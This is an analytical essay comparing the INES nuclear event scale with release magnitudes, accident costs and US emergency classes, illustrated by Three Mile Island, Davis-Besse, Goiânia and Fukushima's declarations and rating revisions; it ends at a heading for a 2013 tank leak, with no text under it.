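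For Kyshtym he uses a release of 1 million TBq, in the middle of a wide range of estimates. In the IAEA's worked example of a very similar explosion, the release is 1,000 TBq of strontium-90 and 13 TBq of caesium-137, equivalent to about 20,500 TBq of iodine-131, or a magnitude of 5.6. Without Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, the catastrophic group contains only Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two accidents rated Level 7 on INES. The forecast of one every 12 to 15 years then rests on two accidents instead of four.

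The magnitude scale also leaves out much of what INES covers. In 1999 an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, gave workers fatal doses of radiation. The accident is Level 4 on INES, but Smythe estimates its magnitude at only about 1.6, because little radioactive material escaped. A near miss has no magnitude, since nothing is released. Smythe also excludes discharges to water and several serious accidents with no reliable release figures. His scale is more precise than INES for large releases and would be a useful supplement, but it can't replace INES.

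### Ratings compared with costs

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared INES ratings with the cost of accidents. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 that had caused at least one death or $50,000 of damage. For each event, they added up costs such as destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, fines and lost production, plus $6 million for every death.

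They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against INES level. On average, cost rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each level, not ten. Level 3 and Level 4 events did not differ clearly in cost. Fukushima cost so much that it would need to be rated Level 10.6 to fall on the line.

This last figure is a reason not to use INES levels as a stand-in for economic damage, since they understate how much worse the largest accidents are. It does not show that Fukushima has the wrong rating because, as the study acknowledges, INES does not measure money. The cost of an accident depends on how valuable the surrounding land is and how many people have to leave, and INES deliberately ignores both.

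Wheatley and colleagues also compared INES levels with Smythe's magnitudes and found that the release grew about 50-fold with each level. They took this as evidence that accidents with large releases had been rated too low. However, INES levels for reactors do not always depend on the release, and the comparison uses Smythe's 33 magnitudes, including the doubtful ones for Three Mile Island and Kyshtym. Their finding that the four largest releases form a separate class of runaway disasters also relies on those doubtful magnitudes. That test used only 15 accidents, so two wrong values could make a large difference.

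### Self-assessment and missing ratings

Countries rate their own accidents, and they have reasons to make them look less serious. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that countries began to underrate events after 1980, because INES levels in their data fell by more than costs did. They also question the objectivity of INES because the IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear power. The IAEA doesn't assign the ratings, though, so the countries and operators that assign them have a more direct conflict of interest. But the IAEA says regulators may feel pressure to choose too high a level.

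The argument for self-assessment is that only the organisations managing an accident have detailed information about the plant. This is convincing in the first days, but less so months later, when outside experts could review the evidence. A committee of senior experts checks whether countries apply the scale consistently, but it does this to improve the guidance and does not issue authoritative ratings of its own.

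Outside researchers can check the size of a large release by working backwards from radiation measurements taken far from the plant. Each level also covers a wide range of releases, so a disputed estimate is less likely to change the rating. Smythe cites two estimates of the Fukushima release that differ by a factor of two, and both are more than ten times the threshold for Level 7. Countries have more room to choose a convenient level for smaller events, where the rating depends on judgements about safety provisions that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

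Many events have no INES rating. Wheatley and colleagues found levels for only 72 of their 174 events, including 74% of those in Western Europe, 26% in Asia and 20% in North America. Some gaps are unavoidable because INES began in 1990 and its use is voluntary. Ratings from different periods may also not be fully comparable. World Nuclear News' *IAEA revising INES event reporting scale* reported that, before the 2008 edition of the manual, the procedures were not detailed enough for countries to rate events with radiation sources and transport consistently. The 2008 edition added guidance but did not change the underlying method.

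The IAEA says nobody should use INES to compare the safety of countries or plants, because countries report minor events differently and serious ones are rare. That justifies caution with the statistics, but not withholding the data. In 2014 the IAEA's public website showed only events posted in the past year, and people needed a national officer's permission to see the archive. A complete public archive, with the reasons for each rating, would let outsiders check whether countries treat similar events alike.

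## Why an emergency class cannot be converted into an INES rating

If every general emergency were eventually rated Level 5, officials could publish a rating as soon as the operator declared the class. The NRC's staff once thought such a conversion was possible. In August 1989, while international experts were still discussing a common severity scale, *Event Severity Scales for Commercial Power Reactor Facilities* (Taylor, 1989) told the NRC's commissioners that a fixed relationship could link the US emergency classes to the new scale.

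US events show why an emergency class cannot be converted into an INES rating. The table below sorts them by both. A high class means a site area emergency or general emergency, and a high rating means Level 3 or above.

| | High rating | Low rating, or outside INES |
|---|---|---|
| **High class** | Three Mile Island accident, 1979: general emergency, Level 5 | Three Mile Island intrusion, 1993: site area emergency, but a security event that INES does not cover |
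| **Low class or none** | Davis-Besse corrosion, 2002: no class, Level 3 | 18 reactor events, 1995–2000: mostly alerts, none above Level 2 |

### Four combinations of class and rating

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island fits what a conversion would predict. The operator declared a general emergency on the first morning. Two days later the governor of Pennsylvania recommended that pregnant women and preschool children within five miles leave, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI Chronology*. INES did not exist yet, so Travers (2001), in *Expanded NRC Participation in the Use of the International Nuclear Event Scale*, says only that the accident "would have been rated level 5".

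Fourteen years later, at 6:53 am on 7 February 1993, a man drove a station wagon through a gate at the same site and into the turbine building (Lochbaum, 2018, *Three Mile Island Intruder*). The shift supervisor declared a site area emergency at 7:07, when nobody knew whether the car contained a bomb. Searchers found the man hiding near a condenser four hours after he broke in. An Army team and a sniffer dog found no explosives, and the emergency ended at 4:25 pm.

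INES is not meant for security events, so the intrusion probably belongs outside the scale. The NRC treated a similar case that way in 1999, when someone found a suspicious device at the San Onofre plant in California. Still, the intrusion and the bombing of the World Trade Center 19 days later led the NRC to require plants to protect against vehicle bombs.

An event at Davis-Besse in Ohio received a high INES rating but no emergency class. In March 2002, maintenance workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's head. The vessel is part of the cooling circuit, and NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes the event as the near-failure of one of the plant's three barriers. The NRC reported it to the IAEA as Level 3, according to NRC's *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002). Yet on the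 form for NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation (Second Update)*, staff left all four emergency classes blank and marked "Not Applicable".

Nobody knew about the danger while the reactor was running with a hole in its vessel head. When workers found the hole, the reactor was already shut down, and NRC slides from the time describe the plant as in a safe condition. The operator never had evidence of an urgent threat while the threat existed, so it never had a reason to declare an emergency class.

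Most US emergencies are minor by both emergency class and INES rating. Travers reported on 20 reactor events that the NRC had rated since 1995. The operator had declared an alert or a higher class in 18 of them, but none of the 20 was rated above Level 2. The NRC rated eight events Level 0 and five "out of scale", a label for events with no bearing on nuclear or radiation safety. At most two of these 13 events had no alert or higher class, so at least 11 of the 18 emergencies were Level 0 or out of scale.

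Most of the 18 were presumably alerts, because higher classes are rare. Government Executive (1996), a magazine for US officials, counted three site area emergencies since 1981, compared with three alerts in 1994 alone.

NRC's *INES Reports 1995-2000* includes a tornado near the Robinson reactor in South Carolina, a release of hazardous gas from a chemical plant that affected Waterford in Louisiana, and a fire in a control-room lighting panel at Palo Verde in Arizona. Any of these could have led to something worse, so calling in extra staff made sense even though all three turned out to be minor.

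The 1987 Goiânia accident also had a high rating, Level 5, and no plant emergency class, but for a different reason from Davis-Besse. The radiotherapy source had been abandoned, so nobody was monitoring it from a control room and no operator had action levels for it.

### Why the grades diverge

An operator can declare the highest emergency class based on a forecast that may not come true. Suppose a plant has lost all power and the operator declares a general emergency because it expects the fuel to overheat. A crew then restores power an hour before that would have happened. The fuel is intact and nothing has escaped, so the rating cannot be higher than Level 3. If the crew had needed several more hours, the same declaration could have been followed by a Level 5 accident, or by a Level 7 accident if the containment had also failed. The class cannot be converted into a rating at the moment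 of declaration because the rating depends on what happens next.

An INES rating cannot be converted back into an emergency class either. Level 5 includes both Three Mile Island, where the plant declared a general emergency, and Goiânia, which did not involve a nuclear plant and so had no emergency class.

The two grades tend to agree for the largest accidents. A reactor release big enough for Level 6 or 7 would endanger people outside the site, so the operator should have declared a general emergency. Some descriptions of the levels reflect this, such as an older INES chart that described a Level 6 release as "likely to require full implementation of planned countermeasures". This wording describes what a release of that size would usually call for, regardless of what officials did, but it probably encourages people to treat the levels as instructions.

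In July 2002 the industry group NEI proposed bringing the two grades closer together. It wanted INES to use the same measures of fuel damage as its own emergency action levels. These depend on how much of the radioactive material in the narrow gap between the fuel and its metal tubes has escaped:

- **More than 20%, reaching the containment:** Level 5, matching a general emergency.
- **More than a few per cent, reaching the containment:** Level 4, matching a site area emergency.
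- **More than a few per cent, staying in the cooling water:** Level 3, matching an alert.

This might have worked for damaged fuel, because both grades would have relied on evidence that operators can collect during the event. But it would not have worked for the hole at Davis-Besse, the intruder at Three Mile Island or the source in Goiânia.

The proposal would also have made high ratings harder to reach. NEI's figures imply that its proposed Level 4 threshold for a pressurised-water reactor was roughly 15 times the existing one. NEI argued that the existing criteria could give an alarming rating to a minor fuel leak and damage public confidence. The concern is reasonable, but the industry also had an obvious interest in lower ratings. The IAEA kept the lower thresholds in its 2008 manual.

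### Attacks and war

An attack can lead an operator to declare an emergency class but is not supposed to receive an INES rating. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the IAEA's manual includes the theft of radioactive sources, even though theft is also a security failure. Presumably the manual includes it because a stolen source, like a lost one, can injure people who don't know what it is.

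The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022, is a harder case. Fighting has repeatedly cut the plant off from outside power. Officials could have rated the loss of power under the defence-in-depth criterion if a storm had caused it. Shelling may have the same effect on safety, but a strict reading of the manual puts the event outside INES because it is related to security. A looser reading would let officials rate the weakened safety provisions regardless of who caused the damage.

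Officials would also have to settle who assigns the rating. The plant is in Ukraine, but the seizure put it and its instruments under Russian control. Ukraine's regulator could therefore have the authority to rate an event without being able to inspect the equipment that failed.

Emergency action levels avoid the first problem because they depend on whether the plant has power, not on who cut the line. They don't avoid the second, because someone in the control room still has to declare the class and tell the authorities outside, which could be difficult with a front line between them.

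INES, read strictly, has no level for a large release caused by an attack. Officials would very likely rate it anyway, because the press would ask for a comparison with Chernobyl and scientists in other countries could estimate the release. But without a clear rule, there would probably be a political argument about the rating during the emergency. The IAEA could reduce that risk by stating in advance whether countries may rate the safety consequences of an attack.

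### How the United States uses INES

The United States uses INES mainly to inform other countries. In January 1993, the NRC announced a two-year trial in which it would send ratings to the IAEA but keep using its own four emergency classes to inform the US public (NRC, 1993). The NRC's commissioners extended this limited participation in May 1995 (Hoyle, 1995, *NRC Participation in World Use of the International Nuclear Event Scale*).

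Under this policy, the NRC normally rated a reactor event only if the operator had declared an alert or a higher class. Tornadoes and gas leaks therefore qualified, but a serious defect found during maintenance might not. Staff could make exceptions for events of particular interest, as they did for two of the 20 that Travers described. The NRC says it sent the IAEA 32 reports between February 1993 and September 2001.

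In January 2002 the NRC announced that it would consider every reported event for a rating, including events at fuel plants and in transport. Less than two months later, workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. Under the old policy, that event, the most serious in the table after the 1979 accident, would have needed an exception to be rated.

The NRC rates events itself and now sends the IAEA a rating if an event is Level 2 or above or attracts international public interest. When Travers recommended the wider screening, he expected about one reactor event and fewer than five other events a year to reach Level 2.

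NEI was uneasy about the change because an event could now be reported abroad as Level 2 or 3 without meeting any US emergency action level. It asked for operators to see each report before the NRC sent it. Checking the facts with the operator is sensible, but NEI also wanted operators to have time to prepare a public relations response. That is a poor reason to delay a rating, since INES is supposed to inform people promptly.

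### The case for a single scale

In 1989, Taylor made a good case for using one scale. Plants, states and federal agencies already used the emergency classes in their plans and training, and the classes served to organise the response and inform the public. He warned that a separate public scale could cause confusion in a real emergency. A resident who hears "site area emergency" in the morning and "Level 0" in the evening might reasonably wonder which to believe.

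INES has also been slow to become familiar. When the IAEA extended it to cover transport, Live Science's *Nuclear Event Rating Scale Revamped* reported that even experts did not know it well. People who live near a US plant have a more practical reason to learn the emergency classes, because the class affects what they may have to do.

By 1995 the NRC's staff had used both systems for two years and found no apparent confusion, according to Travers. This is weak evidence, because few Americans can have noticed the ratings. Over the following years, rating events took the staff about ten hours a year, and no event was rated above Level 2. Confusion is much more likely in a major accident, when both grades are in the news.

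The difficulty is deciding what a single scale should measure. On a scale of urgency, Davis-Besse would have had no grade, leaving the public no simple way to learn that a barrier had nearly failed. If the scale measured the severity of what had happened, the supervisor at Three Mile Island would have had nothing to declare at 7:07, and plant staff would have had to wait for the search of the car.

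A scale could instead grade each event by its urgency or its severity, whichever was higher. The intrusion would then stay on record as a grave event, although nobody found a bomb. Emergency staff would be called out for the hole at Davis-Besse, although the reactor was already shut down. If the grade no longer triggered action, this would not happen, but the scale would no longer do the job of an emergency class.

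France's six-level scale of 1988 partly combined an emergency class with a severity rating. Level 5 included accidents that only threatened a release, if the threat was serious enough to justify protective measures outside the site. Three Mile Island was the example. A threat that officials averted could therefore be rated as high as Level 5. INES also rates Three Mile Island at Level 5, but because of the melted fuel, which investigators could still check years later.

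A single scale would also require a choice between speed and trust. Taylor recognised this problem for a public severity scale. The operator could assign a grade fastest, but people might suspect a conflict of interest, and different operators would judge similar events differently. The NRC would probably need several days, which is acceptable for a rating but too slow for deciding whether to evacuate.

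The strongest objection is that a single scale would discourage operators from declaring emergencies. A supervisor can declare an emergency class on incomplete evidence, and if the threat passes, the event may be rated Level 0 or not rated at all. If the declaration also set the event's public rating, a cautious declaration would do the company much more harm. NEI's concern about the reputational effects of ratings suggests that operators would feel this pressure. It would be greatest in the first 15 minutes, when hesitation is most dangerous.

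Officials can clear up most of the confusion by explaining both grades in the same statement. After the 1993 intrusion, for example, they could have said that the plant declared a site area emergency because the car might have held a bomb, that searchers found none, and that INES does not rate security events. It also helps that the US classes have names, because numbered classes would be much easier to confuse with the numbered INES levels.

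## Fukushima's emergency declarations and its changing INES ratings

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the six-reactor Fukushima Daiichi plant were running and shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, so the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high flooded most of the generators and switchboards, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. The crews could not keep water flowing into Units 1, 2 and 3, and the fuel in all three melted over the next few days.

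Japan graded the accident under both systems. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency on the first evening, and within 28 hours of the earthquake the government had ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. The INES rating started at Level 3 and reached Level 7 a month later. The largest releases had occurred about four weeks before that final rating, but some news reports treated it as news about the plant's current condition.

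### From the tsunami to the declaration

Japan's law on nuclear emergencies, passed after the 1999 Tokaimura accident, had two steps. Under Article 10, the operator had to notify the government of certain preset events, such as the loss of all AC power for five minutes. Under Article 15, worse events, such as losing every means of injecting water into a reactor, required the prime minister to declare a state of nuclear emergency and give instructions to evacuate or shelter. The preset events worked like emergency action levels, and the declaration was roughly equivalent to a general emergency. The main difference from the US system was that the prime minister, rather than the operator, had to declare the emergency.

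The government's inquiry into the accident gives the times for 11 March in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*:

- **15:42:** The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reports that the plant has lost all alternating current.
- **16:36:** TEPCO concludes that an Article 15 event has occurred, because it may no longer be able to inject water into Units 1 and 2. It reports this at about 16:45.
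- **17:35:** The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), has done its own technical checks and gets the industry minister's approval for a declaration.
- **18:30 at the latest:** Prime Minister Naoto Kan approves it.
- **19:03:** The government issues the declaration.
- **19:45:** The chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, announces it at a press conference.

TEPCO was not certain it had lost the ability to inject water, but it rightly erred on the side of caution and treated the condition as met. The declaration came 2 hours and 27 minutes later. A US operator would have had 15 minutes to declare an emergency and would not have needed approval from anyone outside the plant.

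Part of the delay came from Kan's questions. He asked whether the reactors might explode or melt down, how the accident would develop, how much power each unit produced and what the law said. The officials could not answer many of these, and they had not brought the legal texts. Kan then left for a meeting of party leaders before giving his approval.

The law required the prime minister to declare the emergency immediately once the minister had reported it. Most of his questions had no bearing on whether the Article 15 condition was met, though a prime minister would naturally want to know how serious the accident was.

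The water level in Unit 1 was falling in the meantime. According to NISA's later analysis, which the Government of Japan (2011) included in its report to an IAEA conference that June, the water had probably dropped below the top of the fuel by about 17:00, and the core started to melt some time after that. The largest releases came days later, so the delay probably added little to anyone's radiation dose, but nobody could have counted on that at the time.

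Few residents heard about the declaration that evening. *80% of evacuees did not know about Fukushima crisis on 3/11* reports some results from a survey of 10,000 evacuees by an investigation commission that Japan's parliament set up. Only 15% of respondents from Okuma and Futaba, the two towns where the plant stands, knew of the accident by 10 pm. The earthquake and tsunami had damaged the communication systems that local authorities relied on. A prompt declaration would have given the authorities more time, but they would still have needed another way to reach people.

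### Evacuation orders and ratings side by side

The table lists the protective actions for Fukushima Daiichi alongside its provisional INES ratings. Most of the information comes from the Government of Japan's report. The extension of the evacuation order from 3 km to 10 km comes from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, which links about 51,000 residents to the 10 km order.

| Date | Protective actions | Provisional INES rating |
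|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 19:03: nuclear emergency declared. 21:23: evacuation within 3 km, sheltering from 3 to 10 km | Level 3: emergency cooling lost at Units 1 and 2 |
| 12 March | Evacuation widened to 10 km, then to 20 km at 18:25 | Level 4: more than 0.1% of a core's radioactive material released |
| 15 March | About 11:00: sheltering from 20 to 30 km | |
| 18 March | | Level 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3: several per cent of core material released. Level 3 for Unit 4 |
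| 11 April | New evacuation areas announced beyond 20 km | |
| 12 April | | Level 7 for Units 1 to 3 together: size of the release to the air |
| 22 April | Local authorities instructed to set up the new areas | |

Accounts of the accident differ on its first INES rating. The Government of Japan lists Level 3 first, based on what NISA had established at 16:36 on 11 March, but other accounts often give Level 4. Dalton (2011), in the trade news report *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, says that NISA initially rated the accident Level 5.

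The government ordered evacuation out to 20 km and sheltering out to 30 km while the accident was still rated Level 4, the INES level for an accident with local consequences. If officials had waited for a Level 5 rating before ordering evacuation, residents near the plant would have stayed at home until 18 March, through the largest releases on 15 and 16 March.

Prime Minister Kan also declared a nuclear emergency at Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant further down the coast, where the outcome was very different. The tsunami had flooded most of the seawater pumps there too, and three of the reactors lost their normal means of removing heat. Kan made the declaration at 7:45 on 12 March, and the government ordered an evacuation within 3 km, which it widened to 10 km that afternoon.

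But one of Daini's outside power lines had survived, and the crew laid temporary cables to restart the cooling systems. By the morning of 15 March, all four reactors were in cold shutdown, a stable state with the water well below boiling point. Japan apparently rated the loss of cooling at the three worst-affected reactors Level 3. The two plants were hit by the same tsunami and had the same emergency declaration, but their ratings ended up four INES levels apart. Evacuating around Daini was still reasonable, because nobody knew on 12 March that the cables would work.

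### The Level 7 calculation

NISA published its calculation on 12 April in a release available as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). It estimated that the reactors had released 1.3 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1 × 10¹⁵ becquerels of caesium-137 to the air. In terabecquerels (TBq), and with the INES factor of 40 for caesium-137, the sum is

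130,000 + (6,100 × 40) = 374,000 TBq,

which NISA rounded to 370,000. The boundary for Level 7 is about 50,000 TBq.

The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a separate government body that supervised NISA's work, published its own estimate the same day. NISA raised its estimate in June. The table applies the same factor to all of these estimates and to the Chernobyl figures that NISA used for comparison.

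| Estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Total in iodine-131 equivalent (TBq) | Compared with Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, April | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 | 7% |
| NSC, April | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 | 12% |
| NISA, June | 160,000 | 15,000 | 760,000 | 15% |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 | 100% |

Most of the difference between NISA's and the NSC's April totals comes from caesium. Their iodine figures differed by only 15%, but the NSC's caesium figure was about twice as high. Multiplying by 40 turns a gap of 5,900 TBq of caesium into one of 236,000 TBq in the total. Caesium also explains most of NISA's June revision, in which the iodine figure rose by about a quarter and the caesium figure more than doubled.

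Every estimate puts the accident at Level 7, because even the lowest total is more than seven times the boundary. The rating would stand even if NISA had overestimated the release several times over. NISA and the NSC also used different methods for their April estimates. NISA analysed the condition of the reactors, while the NSC worked backwards from radiation measurements in the environment, so they are unlikely to have both overestimated the release by a factor of seven or more.

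NISA described the release as about 10% of Chernobyl's, which fairly summarizes the two April estimates. Based on NISA's June figures, it was closer to 15%.

### Why the rating rose by two levels

Most of the radioactive material had already escaped when Japan announced Level 5 on 18 March. Japan raised the rating to Level 7 on 12 April, and although two levels on the INES scale represent a hundredfold difference in severity, the plant's condition had not become a hundred times worse between those dates.

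Kenkichi Hirose, a government adviser serving the NSC, said that the estimated releases rose sharply on 15 and 16 March, after an explosion damaged part of the containment at Unit 2 (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*, 2011, a Kyodo news agency report). On NISA's April figures, the accident would have passed the Level 7 boundary once about 13% of the total had been released, or 8% on the NSC's figures. It had therefore almost certainly reached Level 7 before 18 March, although nobody had yet added up the release.

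By April the releases were far smaller. The Government of Japan estimated them at between 0.1 and 1 TBq of iodine-131 equivalent an hour. At the higher rate, releasing 50,000 TBq would take more than five years.

The rating method also explains why the rating jumped from Level 5 to Level 7. Officials based the Level 5 ratings mainly on fuel damage, which cannot justify a higher level. They could not go higher until they had an estimate of the radioactive release, and they then raised the rating directly to Level 7.

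NISA also switched from rating Units 1, 2 and 3 separately in March to treating them as a single event in April and adding up their releases, as the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) explained. This could give the impression that three Level 5 accidents had been combined to make a Level 7.

Combining the three reactors reduced the number of ratings but did not raise the highest one. If they released 370,000 TBq between them, at least one must have released at least a third of that, or about 123,000 TBq, which would have been Level 7 on its own. Combining them could have raised the rating if the releases had been smaller. For example, three reactors that each released 20,000 TBq would be Level 6 separately and Level 7 together.

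### How people read the new rating

Some reports gave the impression that the plant was getting worse. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) opened by saying that the "ongoing" release had led Japan to raise the rating, but later said that releases had generally fallen since mid-March. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) more clearly attributed the new rating to new data on the release, not to any change at the plant. Dalton's report called Level 7 a "major threat", but the official label is "major accident", which describes something that has already happened.

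The timing made this misreading more likely, because another strong earthquake hit Fukushima Prefecture on 11 April, the day before the new rating. It cut the plant's outside power, and the pumps injecting water into Units 1, 2 and 3 stopped for 50 minutes. However, the IAEA's briefing on 12 April described the situation as very serious but with early signs of recovery in electrical power and instruments.

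NISA said in its announcement that the rating took account of "information obtained after March 18th", which could mean new information about earlier releases or information about new ones. It also said that radioactive material was still escaping, but not when most of it had escaped. Giving the dates of the largest releases would have prevented a lot of confusion.

Chernobyl was the only other accident at Level 7, so comparisons with it were harder to avoid. The Kyodo report said Japan had recognised that the accident "matches" Chernobyl, although the next paragraph gave the 10% figure. NISA's spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, also said that nobody at Fukushima had died of acute radiation sickness, compared with about 30 people at Chernobyl, that the reactors themselves had not exploded, and that the containment vessels were leaking but still working.

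TEPCO undercut this message on the same day by saying that the total release could eventually exceed Chernobyl's. The company was presumably trying to be candid about a leak it had not stopped. But at 1 TBq an hour, the plant would have taken more than 500 years to reach Chernobyl's total. The warning made sense only if something else went badly wrong, and TEPCO would have done better to say what that might be.

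Other people could have taken Level 7 as a sign that they would have to leave. The IAEA's description of the level mentions "planned and extended countermeasures", and several news reports quoted it. Hirose, when asked, said the new rating would not prompt a review of the 20 km evacuation zone. He was right, because the rating was based on material that had already escaped, regardless of where it had landed.

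However, the day before, the government had announced new evacuation areas beyond 20 km. They included the villages of Iitate and Katsurao, the town of Namie and parts of two other municipalities. Measurements had shown that people there could receive more than 20 millisieverts over the following year, and the government hoped to move them within about a month. It also told people in most of the remaining area between 20 and 30 km to be ready to shelter or leave at short notice.

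Residents heard on Monday that the evacuation would extend beyond 20 km, and on Tuesday that the accident was Level 7 and that the 20 km zone would stay as it was. These announcements were consistent, but to see why, residents had to know that the new evacuation areas depended on local contamination and the rating on the total release. The IAEA covered both announcements in one briefing, under separate headings. It is hard to say how many people thought that one decision had caused the other, but the timing must have encouraged that belief. The government could have reduced the confusion by stating on both days that the two decisions were independent.

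### Did Japan rate the accident too low for too long?

Some foreign experts thought so at the time. On 15 March, when Japan's rating was still Level 4, the head of France's nuclear safety authority said publicly that the accident had reached Level 6. Japan eventually raised its rating to Level 7.

Nishiyama said the delay occurred because Japan had taken time to obtain reliable monitoring data. A good deal of evidence supports this. The Government of Japan reported that most of the local radiation monitoring posts stopped working at the start of the accident. The computer system for tracking the state of the reactors could not receive the plant data it needed. The system for predicting where radioactive material would spread could not perform its main function either, because nobody knew how much was escaping. At the plant, the batteries had run down, leaving the instruments without power.

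This explains why Japan had no good estimate of the release on 18 March, but not fully why it took until 12 April to rate the accident above Level 5. Officials could assign Level 7 without an accurate figure if they were confident that the release was above about 50,000 TBq, and it was probably around ten times that. A rough estimate from environmental measurements might have been enough a week or two before 12 April. The NSC's April estimate used such measurements, but it included data up to 5 April, so analysts would have had less data before then.

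The Government of Japan largely accepted the criticism. Its June report said that it should have issued the provisional rating "more promptly and appropriately", and noted that a month had passed between the third rating and the fourth. (The interval was in fact 25 days.)

An earlier Level 7 rating would have made the government more credible, but it probably would not have protected anyone from radiation. The delay in finding contaminated areas outside the 20 km zone and moving people out of them was more harmful. By 12 April, the NSC calculated that the cumulative dose in parts of the ring between 20 and 30 km had reached nearly 50 millisieverts. Officials needed local measurements sooner to detect such doses, which an INES rating could not have revealed.

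The French statement also raises a question about the IAEA's advice that other countries should not comment on a rating. The IAEA's 2014 guide gives those countries a model reply, which says they are confident that the country with the accident will want to communicate a rating as soon as it can. At Fukushima, the French assessment was closer to the truth than the official rating for four weeks, although outsiders usually know less about the plant. If every foreign regulator had used the model reply, the public would have had only the lower rating. The advice would be easier to accept if it applied for a limited period, such as the first few days, or if foreign regulators could publish release estimates without assigning a level.

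### What the IAEA learned about provisional ratings

The 2014 guide includes an annex on accidents that are still getting worse, which the IAEA based largely on Fukushima. It works out what officials could have known in the first days after 11 March:

| Criterion | What officials knew | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Nothing about the size of the release | Level 0 to 7 |
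| Barriers and controls | Nothing certain about melted fuel | Level 0 to 5 |
| Defence in depth | No cooling | Level 3 |
| **Overall** | | **Level 3 to 7** |

The overall rating had to be at least Level 3, because the highest of the three results counts and the loss of cooling was certain. It could have been as high as Level 7, because a large release was possible. Japan's first rating, Level 3, was the bottom of this range and reflected only the criterion that officials were sure about. The IAEA now warns against rating events this way. A rating should take all three criteria into account, even when some are very uncertain.

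The IAEA suggests saying that the event is "at least Level 3", that there may have been a release, and that officials are trying to determine how large it was. Once it was clear that fuel had melted, officials could have said "at least Level 5".

With this wording, Japan could have described the accident accurately on 18 March without knowing the size of the release. The later Level 7 rating would have supplied information that officials had already said was missing, instead of contradicting an earlier rating. Some people would still have been alarmed, and newspapers would probably have dropped "at least" from their headlines, but officials could have pointed to their original statement.

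If officials know in the first hours only that an accident is somewhere between Level 3 and Level 7, the IAEA thinks it may be better to say "at least Level 3" than to give the whole range. This avoids an early headline about Level 7, but it leaves out the possibility that people near the plant would most want to know about, and many listeners will remember the 3. The emergency message therefore has to tell people plainly that a large release is possible and what they should do.

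When a country revises a rating, the IAEA wants it to say whether the accident has developed further, new information has become available, or analysts have refined an earlier assessment. NISA's announcement on 12 April mostly reflected new information, and saying so directly would have made clear whether the plant was getting worse. The IAEA also recommends repeating the current rating at regular intervals, even if nothing has changed, and indicating when it might change, so that outside experts have less reason to speculate.

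Fukushima also shows why it matters whether a provisional rating describes events so far, as in the INES manual, or forecasts the outcome, as in the 2014 guide. Japan's early ratings followed the manual, so Level 3 was defensible on the evening of 11 March, when the plant had lost its emergency cooling but no release was known.

A rating based on a forecast would have been higher, because the accident was likely to reach at least Level 5 unless someone restored power. TEPCO's representatives told Kan that evening that fuel damage could follow fairly quickly if the situation deteriorated, and that the batteries needed for the remaining cooling systems would last about eight hours.

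But a rating based on forecasts would have been too high at Daini. On the morning of 12 March, three of its reactors were heating up without normal cooling, and a cautious analyst might have forecast melted fuel there too. Because the crew prevented this, officials would then have had to lower the rating, and the public might have concluded that they had exaggerated the danger. Using forecasts leads to fewer upward revisions when accidents get worse, but more downward revisions when crews bring accidents under control.

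Officials could reasonably combine the two documents by announcing a rating of "at least" a given level. They would base the level on what has definitely happened, as the manual expects, while making clear that the final rating may be higher. They could then leave the forecast to the emergency declaration, which is designed to act on one. On 12 March, they would have announced at least Level 3 at Daini along with the evacuation order, and would not have had to correct either statement when the reactors cooled down.

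### One rating for several reactors

In March 2011 Japan filed eight ratings for the two Fukushima plants, three at Level 5 and five at Level 3, according to World Nuclear News. They covered lost cooling, a radioactive release, a fuel pool and the overall effect on the plants.

The trade press had trouble keeping track of the ratings, and residents had even less chance of working out what all eight meant for them. In *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, published on 18 March, Dalton (2011) placed the core damage in Units 3 and 4, although Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. The IAEA's log lists the Level 5 ratings under Units 1, 2 and 3. In April, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Unit 4 was still at Level 3, but noted that an industry group had moved it to the higher level in its chart.

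Under the 2014 guide, if one external event, such as an earthquake, causes releases from several facilities on a site, officials should add the releases together and give them a single rating. If the damage stays inside the site, or only the safety provisions fail, they should rate each unit separately.

This distinction is sensible because people downwind are exposed to the total release, whichever reactor it came from, while damage that stays inside a building mainly concerns that building. The rule also fits what Japan did in April, when it gave Units 1 to 3 one rating for their combined release and left Unit 4 at Level 3.

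Countries can still choose whether to announce the highest rating, the rating for each unit or a range. When one reactor core has melted and a neighbouring one has narrowly avoided melting, the IAEA thinks a single statement covering both may work best. Events at different sites normally keep separate ratings, so Daini would not be included in Daiichi's Level 7 rating.

A combined rating loses some information. Someone counting Level 7 accidents will count Fukushima once, although three reactors melted down and at least one of them released enough radioactive material for Level 7 by itself. This hardly matters for public communication, but it could matter a lot to researchers who use INES levels to estimate how often reactors fail, and they would need the figures for each unit.

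### The 2013 tank leak

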